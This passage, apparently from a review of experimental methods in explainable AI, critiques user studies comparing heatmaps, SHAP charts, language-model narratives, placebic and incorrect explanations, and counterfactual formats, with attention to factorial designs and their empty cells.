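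The tree, the basic text and the program are close to equivalent by construction. The modified text is less certain to match them, because someone who simplifies a sentence can easily merge two conditions or drop a threshold. A researcher could check by trying to rebuild the tree from the modified text alone. The result wouldn't affect the tree's lead over the basic text, but it might change how we interpret the preference for the modified text, which people may have liked partly because it contained less information.

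Participants with little background in computer science did comparatively better with the modified text. But only 46 people reported any such background, about a dozen per format, so the study provides little evidence about how programmers read these explanations.

Interactive formats raise a further problem because people can choose how much to read. *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?* (2024) gave 39 people the same information about the training data of an AI hiring tool, either as a continuous story or as answers to questions they chose to ask. The researcher matched the word count and reading level and ran several pilots so that neither version would feel more thorough. People who read the story connected more issues in their critiques of the tool. People who asked questions wrote more precise critiques but missed problems they had not thought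 to ask about. Both versions made the same information available, but participants read different amounts of it. Logging which answers people opened would help show whether the format changed how they reasoned or only what they read.

### Misreading coloured words

Text classifiers often come with a heatmap in which a darker background marks a more influential word. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, asked whether people read these colours accurately. Fifty crowdworkers each saw 150 short sentences from online reviews and rated, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each had been to the model. The colours actually came from random scores rather than a model, so that long words would be no more likely to be dark than short ones. If people rated long words higher than short ones of the same colour, the cause would have to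 be the display or the reader.

The researchers separated these influences with a statistical model that estimates a curve for each factor, such as word length, while allowing for each participant's habits. Colour had by far the strongest effect, as it should. But people also gave higher ratings to longer words, up to about eight letters, and lower ratings to words in longer sentences. Ratings rose gradually during the experiment. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment also got higher ratings, which suggests that people partly reported what they would have found important. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why punctuation would matter.

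A second study repeated the task with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking scenario, and a third used 60 people and scores from integrated gradients, a real attribution method. Apart from colour itself, only word length had a significant effect in all three studies. Capital letters and grammatical role affected ratings only in the German study. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) later found that both affected ratings for Wikipedia sentences, as did word length and a sentence's place in the experiment, whether the scores were random or SHAP values.

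The third study also compared displays, showing each participant 50 sentences as ordinary heatmaps, 50 with bars above the words, and 50 as heatmaps with corrected colours. A long word gets a larger patch of colour in a heatmap, but every bar has the same width. As Schuff and colleagues expected, the effect of word length disappeared with the bars. The corrected heatmaps used the first study's results to darken words people tend to underrate and lighten words they overrate. This correction removed the upward drift in ratings over time but introduced a new distortion by word length.

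Neither display removed most of the other distortions. People still judged each word against its neighbours, rating it lower if other words in the sentence had higher scores. Schuff and colleagues had expected bars to fix this, because a bar has a visible minimum and maximum, while a reader of a heatmap may not know what the darkest possible red looks like. Strictly speaking, this makes bars slightly more informative to a reader who has no colour key, but the extra information apparently didn't help with this problem.

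### Scores rewritten as prose

In all these experiments except the one with hand-simplified text, a researcher can trace each version back to the same source. This is much harder when a language model writes one of the versions. Developers increasingly give a SHAP table to a language model and ask for a readable account of the decision. The model may change the content as well as the format, by dropping some scores, altering others and adding reasons that aren't in the table.

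One way to check the prose is to turn it back into a table. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) had a second language model read each narrative, without the SHAP scores, and extract every feature's rank, the direction of its effect and any value the text gave for it. A program then compared these with the original table. Accuracy for each of the three is the share of statements that were correct. In a validation test, the method flagged all 60 narratives written from scrambled tables and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct ones.

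The researchers then reversed the signs in the tables so that, for example, scoring goals appeared to lower a football team's chances of an award. Depending on the language model, 15% to 31% of the signs in the resulting narratives matched the original table instead of the reversed one. With unaltered tables, the error rate was about 4% or less. The models seem to have written what was plausible instead of what the reversed table showed. This is a serious fault in an explanation, because surprising scores are often the ones people most need to see.

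Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, found the same tendency with unaltered tables. Five language models explained 400 unfavourable predictions about borrowers, employees, students and law school applicants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly stated whether a feature had helped or hurt the person 98.6% of the time, and GPT-4o mini 71.2%. In 86% of the errors, the text presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad outcome. GPT-4o mini did this in 37 of 39 cases where an employee's one to five years of experience had counted in their favour. Other narratives told students with no failed classes that they had "faced challenges in the past", or blamed a student's poor health, which the predictive model did not use.

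The extraction was reliable, with no errors in 94 of the 100 narratives that Van den Bulck and colleagues checked by hand. But a narrative can pass such a check and still have less content than a chart. Suppose the bank's applicant reads: "Your four missed payments were the main reason for the refusal. Your income helped, but your debt counted against you." The order, the directions and the number of missed payments are all correct, yet a reader can't recover the SHAP scores of −21, +9 and −6. The check misses this loss because it compares facts about the applicant, such as the four missed payments, and not the scores. The text also omits the amounts of income and debt, which doesn't lower its accuracy because the check covers only what a narrative states. Van den Bulck and colleagues separately count how many of the top three features each narrative mentions, which would reveal a missing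 feature but not a missing number.

An automatic check can also guide revisions. He and Martens (2026) built a system, described in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, in which one component extracts the ranks, directions and values, and another rewrites the text to correct any mismatch. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the simplest version of the system cut unfaithful narratives from 30 to 3 out of 100 in two rounds of revision. When they added a component that suggested improvements to the text's flow, ranking accuracy fell on four of the five datasets. The narratives are probably somewhat less faithful than these results suggest, because the same check guided the revisions and scored them. The check also counts a missing value as correct, so a rewrite passes if it replaces a wrong number with "many".

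None of these checks deals well with added reasons, such as "lenders see missed payments as a sign of poor planning", which are new content whether or not they are true. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues asked for short suggestions of why each feature mattered, and tried to detect bad ones by using a language model to measure how improbable they were. This worked for most isolated sentences that they had altered by hand, but not consistently for reasons that language models wrote to fit a reversed table.

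The tone can vary as well. Van den Bulck and colleagues changed the label in the prompt from girl to boy and kept everything else the same. GPT-4.1 then wrote less positively about the girls' results, with average sentiment falling from 0.44 to 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1.

For an experiment on displays, template sentences that each state one score avoid these problems. A researcher who wants more natural prose should give the language model every score in the chart, require it to state each one and forbid it to add reasons. Someone then has to check each text against the table before any participant reads it. The chart group should also see the same number of features as the text group. The narratives in these three studies covered only the top three or four features, so comparing them with a full SHAP chart would change the content as well as the format.

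## Studies that keep the display and change the content

The reverse experiment fixes the display and varies the information in it. The bank would show every group the same bar chart, with the same labels, colours and scale, but only one group would get the scores that SHAP returned. For the applicant with four missed payments, the versions might be:

| Content | What participants see |
|---|---|
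| Accurate | Missed payments −21, income +9, current debt −6, years in present job +3, age of account +1 |
| Degraded | The same scores with random errors of a few points |
| Wrong | The same five numbers on the wrong features, such as age of account −21 and missed payments +3 |

A fourth group might get an explanation that contains no information. Researchers usually use sentences for this ("The model used this applicant's details to calculate the score"), because it is hard to do with a chart. Five equal bars, for example, would suggest that the features mattered equally.

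If all the groups do equally well, the scores in the chart made no difference. Any advantage the groups have over people who saw no explanation must then come from the chart itself or from the mere presence of an explanation. The researcher still has to show that the groups really are equal, because a small sample or an impossible task can also make them look alike.

The numbers in the wrong version above still add up to −14, so participants who know the base value of 70 can work out the output of 56 and correctly predict a refusal. A researcher running a forward simulation study would therefore have to change the total as well.

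### Heatmaps that miss by a known amount

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, an experiment by Gregor Baer and three colleagues, varied the correctness of explanations in four steps. Its 200 participants saw curves on unlabelled axes and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. There was no AI. The researchers made each curve by adding an upward bump (class A) or a downward bump (class B) to a random walk, a line that moves up or down at random. The bump took up 30 of the curve's 200 points, could be anywhere, and was hard to find by eye because the random walk had peaks and valleys of about the same size.

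A heatmap over the curve marked the bump's location, but participants still had to work out the answer by checking whether the curve rose or fell there. For one group, the highlighted region matched the bump exactly. For the others, the researchers slid it sideways until it overlapped the bump by 85%, 70% or 55%. They used the same colours, noise and smoothing throughout, so the heatmaps looked alike.

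Participants completed 20 training trials, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then 20 test trials without feedback. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the bump | Participants | Mean test accuracy | Described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

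For each planned comparison, Baer and colleagues tested whether accuracy had fallen and whether they could rule out a fall of 10 percentage points, or two extra errors in 20 trials. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and lower at 70% than at 85%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The estimated fall was 6.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. This result does not show that people can tolerate a 15% error.

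Accuracy fell by only 1.9 points between 70% and 55% overlap, and the researchers could rule out a fall of 10. They suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors make little difference. But the 70% group scored only 54.4%, and guessing gives 50%, so its accuracy could hardly have dropped by 10 points. An easier task, in which people with 70% overlap still scored well above chance, would test the threshold better.

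With exact heatmaps, some people scored very well and others stayed near chance, a split that the averages hide. With the 70% and 55% heatmaps, nobody scored above 75%. Errors in the heatmap seem to have reduced the number of people who caught on, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

Some people predicted well without being able to state the rule. In the 100% group, 23 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right. Twelve of them described the rule correctly, nine described a different pattern, and two described none. The other eleven may have learned to read the highlighted stretch without being able to explain how, though short answers about abstract curves are also hard to score. In the 85% group, 17 people described the rule correctly, but only 8 of them got at least 16 trials right. Knowing the rule is probably less useful when the heatmap partly misses the bump.

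Participants' self-ratings were a poor guide to their accuracy. In the 100% group, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, but so did 40% of the 70% group and 37% of the 55% group, whose accuracy was close to guessing. The five ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 in the 100% group and mostly near zero in the others. These analyses were exploratory, and correlations from about 50 people are imprecise. If the pattern holds, ratings are informative only when the explanations are correct, and researchers usually don't know in advance whether they are.

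### What artificial data gains and loses

Participants in the earlier comparisons of heatmap explainers could often recognise the animal in a photograph without help. Similarly, most people would guess that a bank refuses an applicant with four missed payments, whatever the chart shows. Such knowledge can raise scores in every group, which hides differences between explanations, and it lets people notice and ignore a wrong explanation. Meaningless curves prevent both effects and give researchers a known right answer, so they don't need to estimate correctness with metrics that often disagree.

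This design makes the study less realistic. A real explainer may scatter its errors or consistently favour certain features, instead of shifting one block sideways. Real models also tend to follow more complicated rules. The simulated AI was always right, so an accurate account of the AI was also accurate about the task. A real model may identify a wolf by the snow behind it, and a correct explanation will then describe a bad reason. It is also unknown whether SHAP or LIME is at the 85% or the 70% level, because the study measured correctness as overlap with a known region, while developers usually estimate it by removing features and observing how the output changes.

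The experiment had no group without a heatmap, so it cannot show whether a heatmap with 70% overlap simply doesn't help or makes people do worse than they would without one, by drawing their attention to the wrong place.

Correctness differs somewhat from content here. At 55% overlap, the highlighted region is off by 13 or 14 points to the left or right. A perfect reader might notice this from the training feedback and start checking both sides, so the shift probably removed less content than the percentages suggest. Much of its effect may have come from making the remaining content harder to use.

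### Explanations with no information

The term "placebic" comes from psychology. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters approached 120 people at a university copying machine and asked to use it first. They gave some people no reason, others a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and others an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

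For small favours, 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 93% when given an empty reason and 94% when given a real one. For big favours, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a request when little is at stake and to its substance when compliance takes effort.

Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, points out that the experiment's data do not show that any reason will do, though people often cite it as proof of this. Across all the favours, the real reason worked better than the empty one (62.5% against 50%). The result for small favours comes from groups of only 15 or 16 people. The empty reason's effect was 33 percentage points larger for small favours than for big ones, but the standard error was 19 points. A partial replication in 1985 did not reproduce the finding, and Langer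 and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not".

The design is more useful than the result. The two reasons are about the same length and have the same form, so the gain from a real explanation splits into two parts:

real − none = (placebic − none) + (real − placebic)

The first bracket is the effect of having an explanation at all, and the second is the effect of its content.

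Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used this design to teach chess tactics to workers on Mechanical Turk. After a wrong move in practice, everyone saw the best move. One group also read a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". Another group read what the researchers call an actionable explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" (a fork attacks two pieces at once). Participants then solved new puzzles without help, and earned higher scores for using fewer moves and less time.

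The same researchers ran a larger experiment, *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), in which 189 people chose when imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice scenarios, participants saw the best claiming age and their own error. Two of the three groups also read an explanation. All three groups then did ten test scenarios without explanations.

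| Outcome | None | Placebic | Real | Effect of presence | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copier, small favours | 60% | 93% | 94% | +33 points | +1 point |
| Copier, big favours | 24% | 24% | 42% | 0 | +18 points |
| Chess, test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 | −0.008 | +0.027 |
| Social Security, test error in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 | +0.18 | −0.53 |

In both later experiments, people did significantly better with actionable explanations than with placebic ones, and placebic explanations did not significantly help or harm them. The chess result is weaker than the Social Security result because Shymanski and colleagues discarded 163 of 371 test attempts as unfinished, too slow or full of mistakes, which may have changed the groups in different ways. In the Social Security experiment, though, the actionable group's lead over the group without explanations was significant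 for bonus payments but not for errors.

Satisfaction followed a different pattern. In the chess experiment, none of the three ratings differed significantly between groups. In the second experiment, satisfaction with the AI agent was equivalent for placebic and actionable explanations to within half a point on a seven-point scale. For satisfaction with the practice section and for the explanations' perceived power, the data showed neither a difference nor equivalence. Shymanski and colleagues report that users found the two kinds of explanation equally satisfying, but this is true only of the agent rating. Only one of the three statements behind that rating mentions explanations, while the others are about enjoying the agent and the collaboration.

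The researchers had expected people to prefer a placebic explanation to none, but found no sign of this in either experiment. In the second, people who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice section (a correlation of −0.39 between error and satisfaction) and thought the explanations more powerful (−0.32). Satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to error (−0.07), so a developer who measured only that would have had no reason to choose the explanations that worked.

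Differences in length or layout are unlikely to explain the advantage of the actionable explanations. The placebic and actionable explanations appeared in the same text box. In the three pairs of texts that the researchers published from the Social Security experiment, the placebic versions have 14, 33 and 53 words, and the actionable versions have 16, 19 and 45. These placebic texts were longer overall, so they may have used up a little more of the time limit for practice. The comparison with no explanation isolates the effect of content less well, because that group had no text box and nothing extra to read. In the chess experiment, the rest of the screen also blurred whenever an explanation appeared, which the researchers suspect annoyed people.

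The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves, and the actionable ones taught a strategy. The experiments show that informative text can work better than uninformative text in the same box, but they did not test whether an explainer's output is informative enough to do the same.

### Deliberately incorrect explanations

Unlike a placebic explanation, which adds no information, an incorrect one can mislead people. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to identify birds in photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. Each person saw 12 birds. The AI identified six correctly and six incorrectly, and half the explanations in each set of six were incorrect. One group read a sentence about the bird's features, and the other saw the three training photographs that were most similar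 by the AI's internal measure.

Non-experts were right 48.8% of the time with correct text explanations and 42.9% with incorrect ones. With photographs, the figures were 49.3% and 36.7%. Experts exceeded the AI's 50% accuracy in every case. The harm from incorrect explanations was clearest when the AI was right and a non-expert's first answer was wrong. In those cases, non-experts were significantly less likely to switch to the right answer if the photographs were incorrect, but incorrect text made little difference.

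Morrison and colleagues used "incorrect" in an unusual sense. They called a sentence incorrect if it did not fit a field guide's description of the species the AI had named, and a set of photographs incorrect if at least two of them showed other species. Those photographs were the closest matches by the AI's own measure, so they may have reflected the model accurately. The experiment therefore tested whether the explanation agreed with the AI's answer rather than whether the explanation was correct.

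The incorrect photographs also looked different from the correct ones. When the AI was right, 90% of the incorrect sets mixed several species, and even someone who knows nothing about birds can see that three birds don't match. The mismatch may have worked as a warning, putting non-experts off right answers but helping experts resist wrong ones. When the AI was wrong and experts had started with the right answer, they kept it 57% of the time with incorrect photographs and 29% with correct ones.

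The correct and incorrect explanations also belonged to different pictures. The researchers selected both from the AI's actual output, and a bird whose nearest matches belong to several species is probably harder to identify, which may account for some of the drop in accuracy.

In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) controlled the explanations more closely by having a language model, GPT-4o, write them to order. Their 160 participants sorted photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. They did six alone, then twelve with whatever help their group received, then six more alone. The AI's answer was always right. At the end, participants described each style, and a language model scored the descriptions. Its scores agreed well with those of two human coders.

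| Help in the middle stage | Accuracy with help | Accuracy alone afterwards | Change from first test | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | −2.9 points | 57.2% |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.8 points | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 points | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 points | 54.6% |

While they had help, people with incorrect explanations scored 6.5 points lower than people with correct ones, a significant difference. Compared with people who saw only the AI's answer, those with correct explanations scored 4.6 points higher, and those with incorrect explanations scored 1.9 points lower, a difference that was not significant. Most of the 6.5-point gap may therefore come from the benefit of correct explanations.

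Spitzer and colleagues also describe a lasting "misinformation effect" on people's ability to do the task alone, but the evidence for it is weak. The 9.2-point gap between the correct-explanation and incorrect-explanation groups on the final test was not significant (p = 0.085), and much of it existed before anyone saw an explanation. The correct-explanation group scored about 59% on the first test and the incorrect-explanation group about 52%, so their improvements differed by only 2.5 points. The study has better evidence that incorrect explanations affected what people understood, because the group that received them described the styles significantly less well than the group that saw only the AI's answer.

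### Matching appearance

In a fair test, the altered explanations should look just like the accurate ones. Spitzer and colleagues came close by using the same language model to write both kinds, in at most three sentences. The incorrect texts mentioned only features visible in the photograph, so one might link a real doorway to the wrong style. Participants could not catch the error by looking at the building, but they could check a short guide to the three styles.

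A control heatmap can easily differ from the real one in appearance as well as content. Random heatmaps, which researchers have used as controls in work on detecting deception, tend to scatter colour over many small spots, while an explainer may mark a few connected regions. If people do worse with the random version, they may have had less information or found the picture harder to read. Baer and colleagues instead moved an accurate heatmap to a new position, which keeps the number, size and colour of the patches the same.

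Another method is to show an explanation taken from a different case. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, did this with texts that language models had written about forecasts of a household's electricity use. Accuracy in judging the forecasts was 45.0% with no text, 47.9% with the right text and 45.8% with a text about another week. Average confidence was higher with either text than with none, but the increase for the text about another week was not quite significant (p = 0.051). The judges were language models standing in for human readers, so the experiment needs repeating with people.

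An explanation borrowed from another case has the right style and length, but it still has content of its own. It may give the wrong consumption figures for the week, and a careful reader who has the right figures can spot the error. Borrowing from a similar case makes the error harder to spot, but it also makes the explanation less wrong.

Moving the numbers in the bank's chart to different features keeps the same bars but can make the chart implausible, since few people would expect the age of an account to subtract 21 points from an applicant's score. This changes what Nauta and colleagues call coherence. Participants who distrust the odd chart may do worse, or may ignore it and do better, and in either case the study partly measures what they know about lending. The researcher could ask a separate group to rate the charts for plausibility, then use only the wrong versions rated as plausible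 as the accurate ones.

Researchers can run a similar check on appearance by showing new participants the explanations without the cases and asking them to guess which are accurate. If participants do no better than chance, appearance alone reveals little about accuracy. They would probably be reduced to guessing with Baer and colleagues' heatmaps, because they couldn't tell where the bump is without the curve. They would probably do better than chance with Morrison and colleagues' photographs, because the mixed sets stand out.

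An untidy appearance can itself be informative. A perfect reader who sees three photographs of different species can infer that the model found no close group of matches for this bird. Replacing them with three photographs of one wrong species would make the display tidier but also remove that clue and add a false one, so the researcher cannot match appearance without changing the content again. A partial solution is to compare the scattered wrong explanations with accurate ones that also look scattered.

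## Studies that vary content and format together

An experiment that fixes the display tests content under one condition only. The bank might find that accurate SHAP scores beat degraded ones in a bar chart, and still not know whether they would in sentences. A factorial design answers that question by running every combination. Two sets of content (A and B) in two formats make four groups, or cells, and the researcher assigns participants to them at random. The average scores of the four cells then give three results:

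effect of content = ½ [(A chart − B chart) + (A text − B text)]

effect of format = ½ [(A chart − A text) + (B chart − B text)]

interaction = (A chart − B chart) − (A text − B text)

The first two are main effects. Each is an average over the levels of the other factor and may not describe any real situation, as in the bank's second invented table, so it is best to look at the interaction first. If the interaction is close to zero, each main effect holds in every cell, but if it is large, the researcher has to report the effect of content separately for each format.

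With three formats, describing the interaction takes more than one number, but the question is still whether the gap between A and B changes across formats. Researchers usually test the effect of content, the effect of format and their interaction with an analysis of variance (ANOVA), which gives a p-value for each.

### Points and regions in three displays

VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used a complete design of this kind in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*. They trained a model to approve or reject loan applications based on four features: the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the amount and the term. They explained its rejections with two kinds of counterfactual. A point counterfactual gives one set of values that would have led to approval, such as an income of $854. A region counterfactual gives a range for each feature, such as an income from $412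 to $1,013. The model would approve any application that falls inside all the ranges.

Each kind of explanation appeared as a table of numbers, as template sentences, or as number lines with dots for points and shaded bars for regions. The 252 participants, recruited through Prolific, each worked with one of the six combinations of kind and format and answered 12 questions. In four questions, they had to say which change was most likely to get an application approved, and in another four, what the model would decide on an altered application. In the other four, they had to say which feature of an approved application would be most likely to lead to a rejection if it changed slightly.

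| Outcome | Points | Regions | Main effect of display | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (0–12) | 5.46 | 9.24 | p = 0.75 | p = 0.031 |
| Self-rated understanding (0–25) | 13.49 | 18.33 | p = 0.125 | p = 0.031 |
| Confident predictions (0–4) | 1.31 | 2.17 | p = 0.85 | p = 0.002 |

VanNostrand and colleagues tested eight hypotheses, so they counted a result as significant only if p was below 0.00625. All three differences between points and regions had p-values well below that threshold. Display had no detectable main effect on any of the three outcomes. People were about equally accurate with both displays but answered the questions faster with number lines (about 6.0 minutes) than with sentences (about 8.2 minutes), so the displays were not computationally equivalent in Larkin and Simon's terms.

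The only clear interaction was in confidence, which the researchers measured by counting how often people called an outcome "very likely" instead of "somewhat likely". People were more confident with regions than with points when they read tables or sentences, but there was no detectable difference with number lines (p = 0.92). The main effect of 0.86 answers out of 4 is therefore a poor estimate of the effect with number lines.

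The effect of content on correct answers is very large, partly because of the questions. VanNostrand and colleagues point out that a point counterfactual gives little definite information about an application that doesn't match it exactly, and many of the questions were about such applications. Even a perfect reader would have had to guess at some of them. Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 described judging an application by how close it seemed to the point. The experiment does show that lay readers can use the extra information in a region, which was not certain beforehand, but it would be a mistake to expect a gap of nearly four questions in twelve on other tasks.

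The gap was much smaller in an experiment on house prices. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) gave 236 Mechanical Turk workers a model's price predictions for Dutch houses and asked them to estimate the true prices. The workers saw no explanation, SHAP scores, point counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals (which are much like regions). Compared with no explanation, errors were lower by 0.164 on a standardised scale with intervals, 0.123 with points and 0.097 with SHAP. Only the reduction with intervals was significant, and it was not much larger than the reduction with points. Röber and colleagues call intervals clearly superior to the other explanations in their abstract, but report no significant differences between explanation types in their discussion.

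Röber and colleagues also randomly assigned people to sentences, a table or a visual display, to rule out presentation as the cause of any difference. When they added display and participants' experience to their statistical model as control variables, the estimate for intervals barely changed, to 0.159. This only partly rules out presentation, because a control variable removes the average difference between displays and assumes that each display helps or hurts by the same amount whatever the explanation. They do not report whether the effect of intervals differed between displays, so intervals may have helped people a good deal in one display and not at all in another. Such a pattern would have been hard to detect anyway, with only about 20 people in each of the twelve combinations.

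### SHAP and Occlusion-1 for cancer risk

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) aimed to separate the effects of content and format for feature attributions. Participants read about invented patients and their risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer, as estimated by QCancer, an algorithm that uses symptoms and risk factors. The researchers analysed data from 94 members of the public in the first study and 69 medical students in the UK in the second.

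The explanations came from SHAP or from a simpler method called Occlusion-1. Both compared the patient with a healthy baseline patient of the same sex, a 40-year-old non-smoker with no symptoms. Occlusion-1 resets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others alone, and records the change in predicted risk:

Occlusion-1 score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at baseline)

SHAP averages such changes over all possible orders of the features:

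SHAP score of feature i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features other than i. f(S) is the predicted risk for someone who has this patient's values for the features in S and baseline values for the rest. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

A made-up case with two symptoms shows how the results differ. Suppose the risk is 1% with neither symptom, 3% with only the first, 4% with only the second and 12% with both. Occlusion-1 gives the first symptom 12 − 4 = 8 points and the second 12 − 3 = 9. These add up to 17, although the risk rose by only 11. SHAP gives the first symptom 5 points, the average of 3 − 1 = 2 and 12 − 4 = 8. It gives the second 6, the average of 4 − 1 = 3 and 12 − 3 = 9. These add up to 11.

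Rago and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old smoker with a predicted risk of 31.9%. Her Occlusion-1 scores are 30.8 points for difficulty swallowing, 28.7 for age, 22.1 for indigestion, 17.7 for smoking, 11.3 for loss of appetite and −2.2 for body mass index. Each score is the amount by which removing that feature would lower the predicted risk. Without the difficulty swallowing, for example, the model would put her risk at about 1%. The scores total about 108, so they cannot be shares of her risk. A SHAP chart looks much the same but shows how the gap between her risk and the baseline patient's divides among the features. Neither chart contains the information in the other.

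The study had three versions: a SHAP chart, an Occlusion-1 chart, and Occlusion-1 text with lines such as "indigestion increased this risk by 22.111%". Every participant saw SHAP charts for two patients and one of the Occlusion-1 versions for two others, then rated from 0 to 10 how well they understood each explanation and how much they trusted it. The regressions gave these differences, with 95% confidence intervals:

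| Comparison | Understanding, public | Understanding, students | Trust, public | Trust, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion-1 chart minus SHAP chart | 0.04 (−0.37 to 0.45) | 0.51 (−0.07 to 1.09) | 0.39 (−0.03 to 0.80) | 0.57 (0.04 to 1.10) |
| Occlusion-1 text minus SHAP chart | 0.80 (0.42 to 1.19) | 0.67 (0.18 to 1.16) | 0.46 (0.12 to 0.81) | 0.23 (−0.25 to 0.71) |
| Occlusion-1 text minus Occlusion-1 chart | 1.06 (0.19 to 1.94) | −0.09 (−0.97 to 0.79) | 0.36 (−0.50 to 1.22) | −0.37 (−1.21 to 0.48) |

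The paper prints the last entry as +0.37, but it appears above as −0.37 because the chart had the higher average rating (6.03, against 5.66 for text). The paper also prints an average student trust rating of 6.73 for SHAP charts, which contradicts its statement that people trusted those charts least, so the regressions are safer to rely on.

Rago and colleagues found that both samples rated the two Occlusion-1 versions, taken together, significantly higher than SHAP charts for understanding and for trust. They still conclude that "explanation format, rather than content, is often the critical factor", because the advantage in perceived understanding was significant only for the text version.

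The public's ratings of understanding support this conclusion. The two charts scored almost the same despite their different content, and the text scored higher than either. But the text's 1.06-point advantage over the Occlusion-1 chart is probably slightly inflated. Nobody saw both versions, and the regressions imply that the people who got the text also rated SHAP charts about 0.3 points higher than the chart group did. Compared with each group's own SHAP ratings, the text scored 0.80 points higher and the Occlusion-1 chart 0.04 points higher, which reduces the text's advantage to about 0.76 points.

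The other three columns do not support it. Among students, the Occlusion-1 chart scored 0.51 points higher than SHAP for understanding, and the text scored 0.67 higher. One difference is significant and the other narrowly misses significance, but they are similar in size, and in the direct comparison the text scored slightly lower than the chart. The public's trust ratings follow the same pattern, with advantages of 0.39 and 0.46. Students trusted the Occlusion-1 chart significantly more than the SHAP chart, which suggests an effect of content. Format may still have mattered in those three columns, because the intervals in the bottom row are wide enough to include a difference of most of a point in either direction.

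The two charts also came with different short descriptions, which complicates the comparison between them. The Occlusion-1 percentage was described as how the risk would change if that feature went back to its baseline value. The SHAP percentage was described as "an indicative importance only", aggregated over combinations of other features. A reader might well trust numbers less after such a warning, or feel less sure of understanding them, whatever the bars showed. The bars for features that lowered the risk were also blue in one chart and green in the other, but this probably mattered less.

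Rago and colleagues also tested understanding directly, by asking participants to pick the right definition of a feature's percentage from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Converted from odds, the estimated chance of a correct answer was 32% with SHAP and 24% with Occlusion-1 for a typical member of the public, and 24% and 39% for a typical student. Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably above chance, and neither sample did significantly better with one method than with the other. The test may have been harder with SHAP, because one of the wrong options described the percentage as the portion of the risk associated with the feature, which is a reasonable description of a SHAP score.

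For this test, the researchers merged the Occlusion-1 charts and text, reasoning that format did not matter to the definition. The study's only objective measure of understanding therefore can't be used to compare formats. All the study's evidence in favour of text comes from self-ratings, and people may prefer a format that doesn't help them most, as they did in Tambwekar and Gombolay's experiment.

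### Empty cells

A full version of the cancer-risk design would have had a fourth group, with SHAP scores as text. These are the public's average ratings of their own understanding:

| | Chart | Text |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5.62 | not tested |
| Occlusion-1 | 5.49 | 6.55 |

The three tested combinations do not include SHAP text, and they are equally consistent with two explanations. If SHAP text would have scored 6.68, then text adds 1.06 points to either method, the choice of method hardly matters, and Rago and colleagues are right about this outcome. If SHAP text would have been as hard to follow as the chart and scored 5.62, then text helps only with Occlusion-1, perhaps because "what if this were normal?" is easy to put into a sentence, and the result depends on how well the content suits the format.

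Statistical software can hide the problem. It will fit a model with main effects but no interaction to three cells without a warning, and the model will predict 6.68 for the fourth. That prediction depends entirely on the assumption that the interaction is zero.

Rago and colleagues explain that they left SHAP text out because the method's game-theoretic definition is too complex to put in words that most people would understand, and a simplified version would be unfair to SHAP. But each sentence wouldn't need to explain how the score was calculated. The bars didn't explain this either, and the chart relied on the description beside it. A sentence such as "Indigestion accounts for 6 points of the gap between this patient and the baseline patient" (the number is invented) would give as much information as a bar. Such a sentence might be confusing, but including a group that saw SHAP text would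 have tested this.

Some cells in a study's design are empty because the combination of content and format is impossible. Röber and colleagues crossed four explanation conditions with three displays (a sentence, a table and a chart), but one condition was no explanation, which left nothing to display. Their design is better understood as a three-by-three grid with a separate control group. Researchers can compare each of the nine cells with the control, but they can't use the control to test for an interaction between explanation and display.

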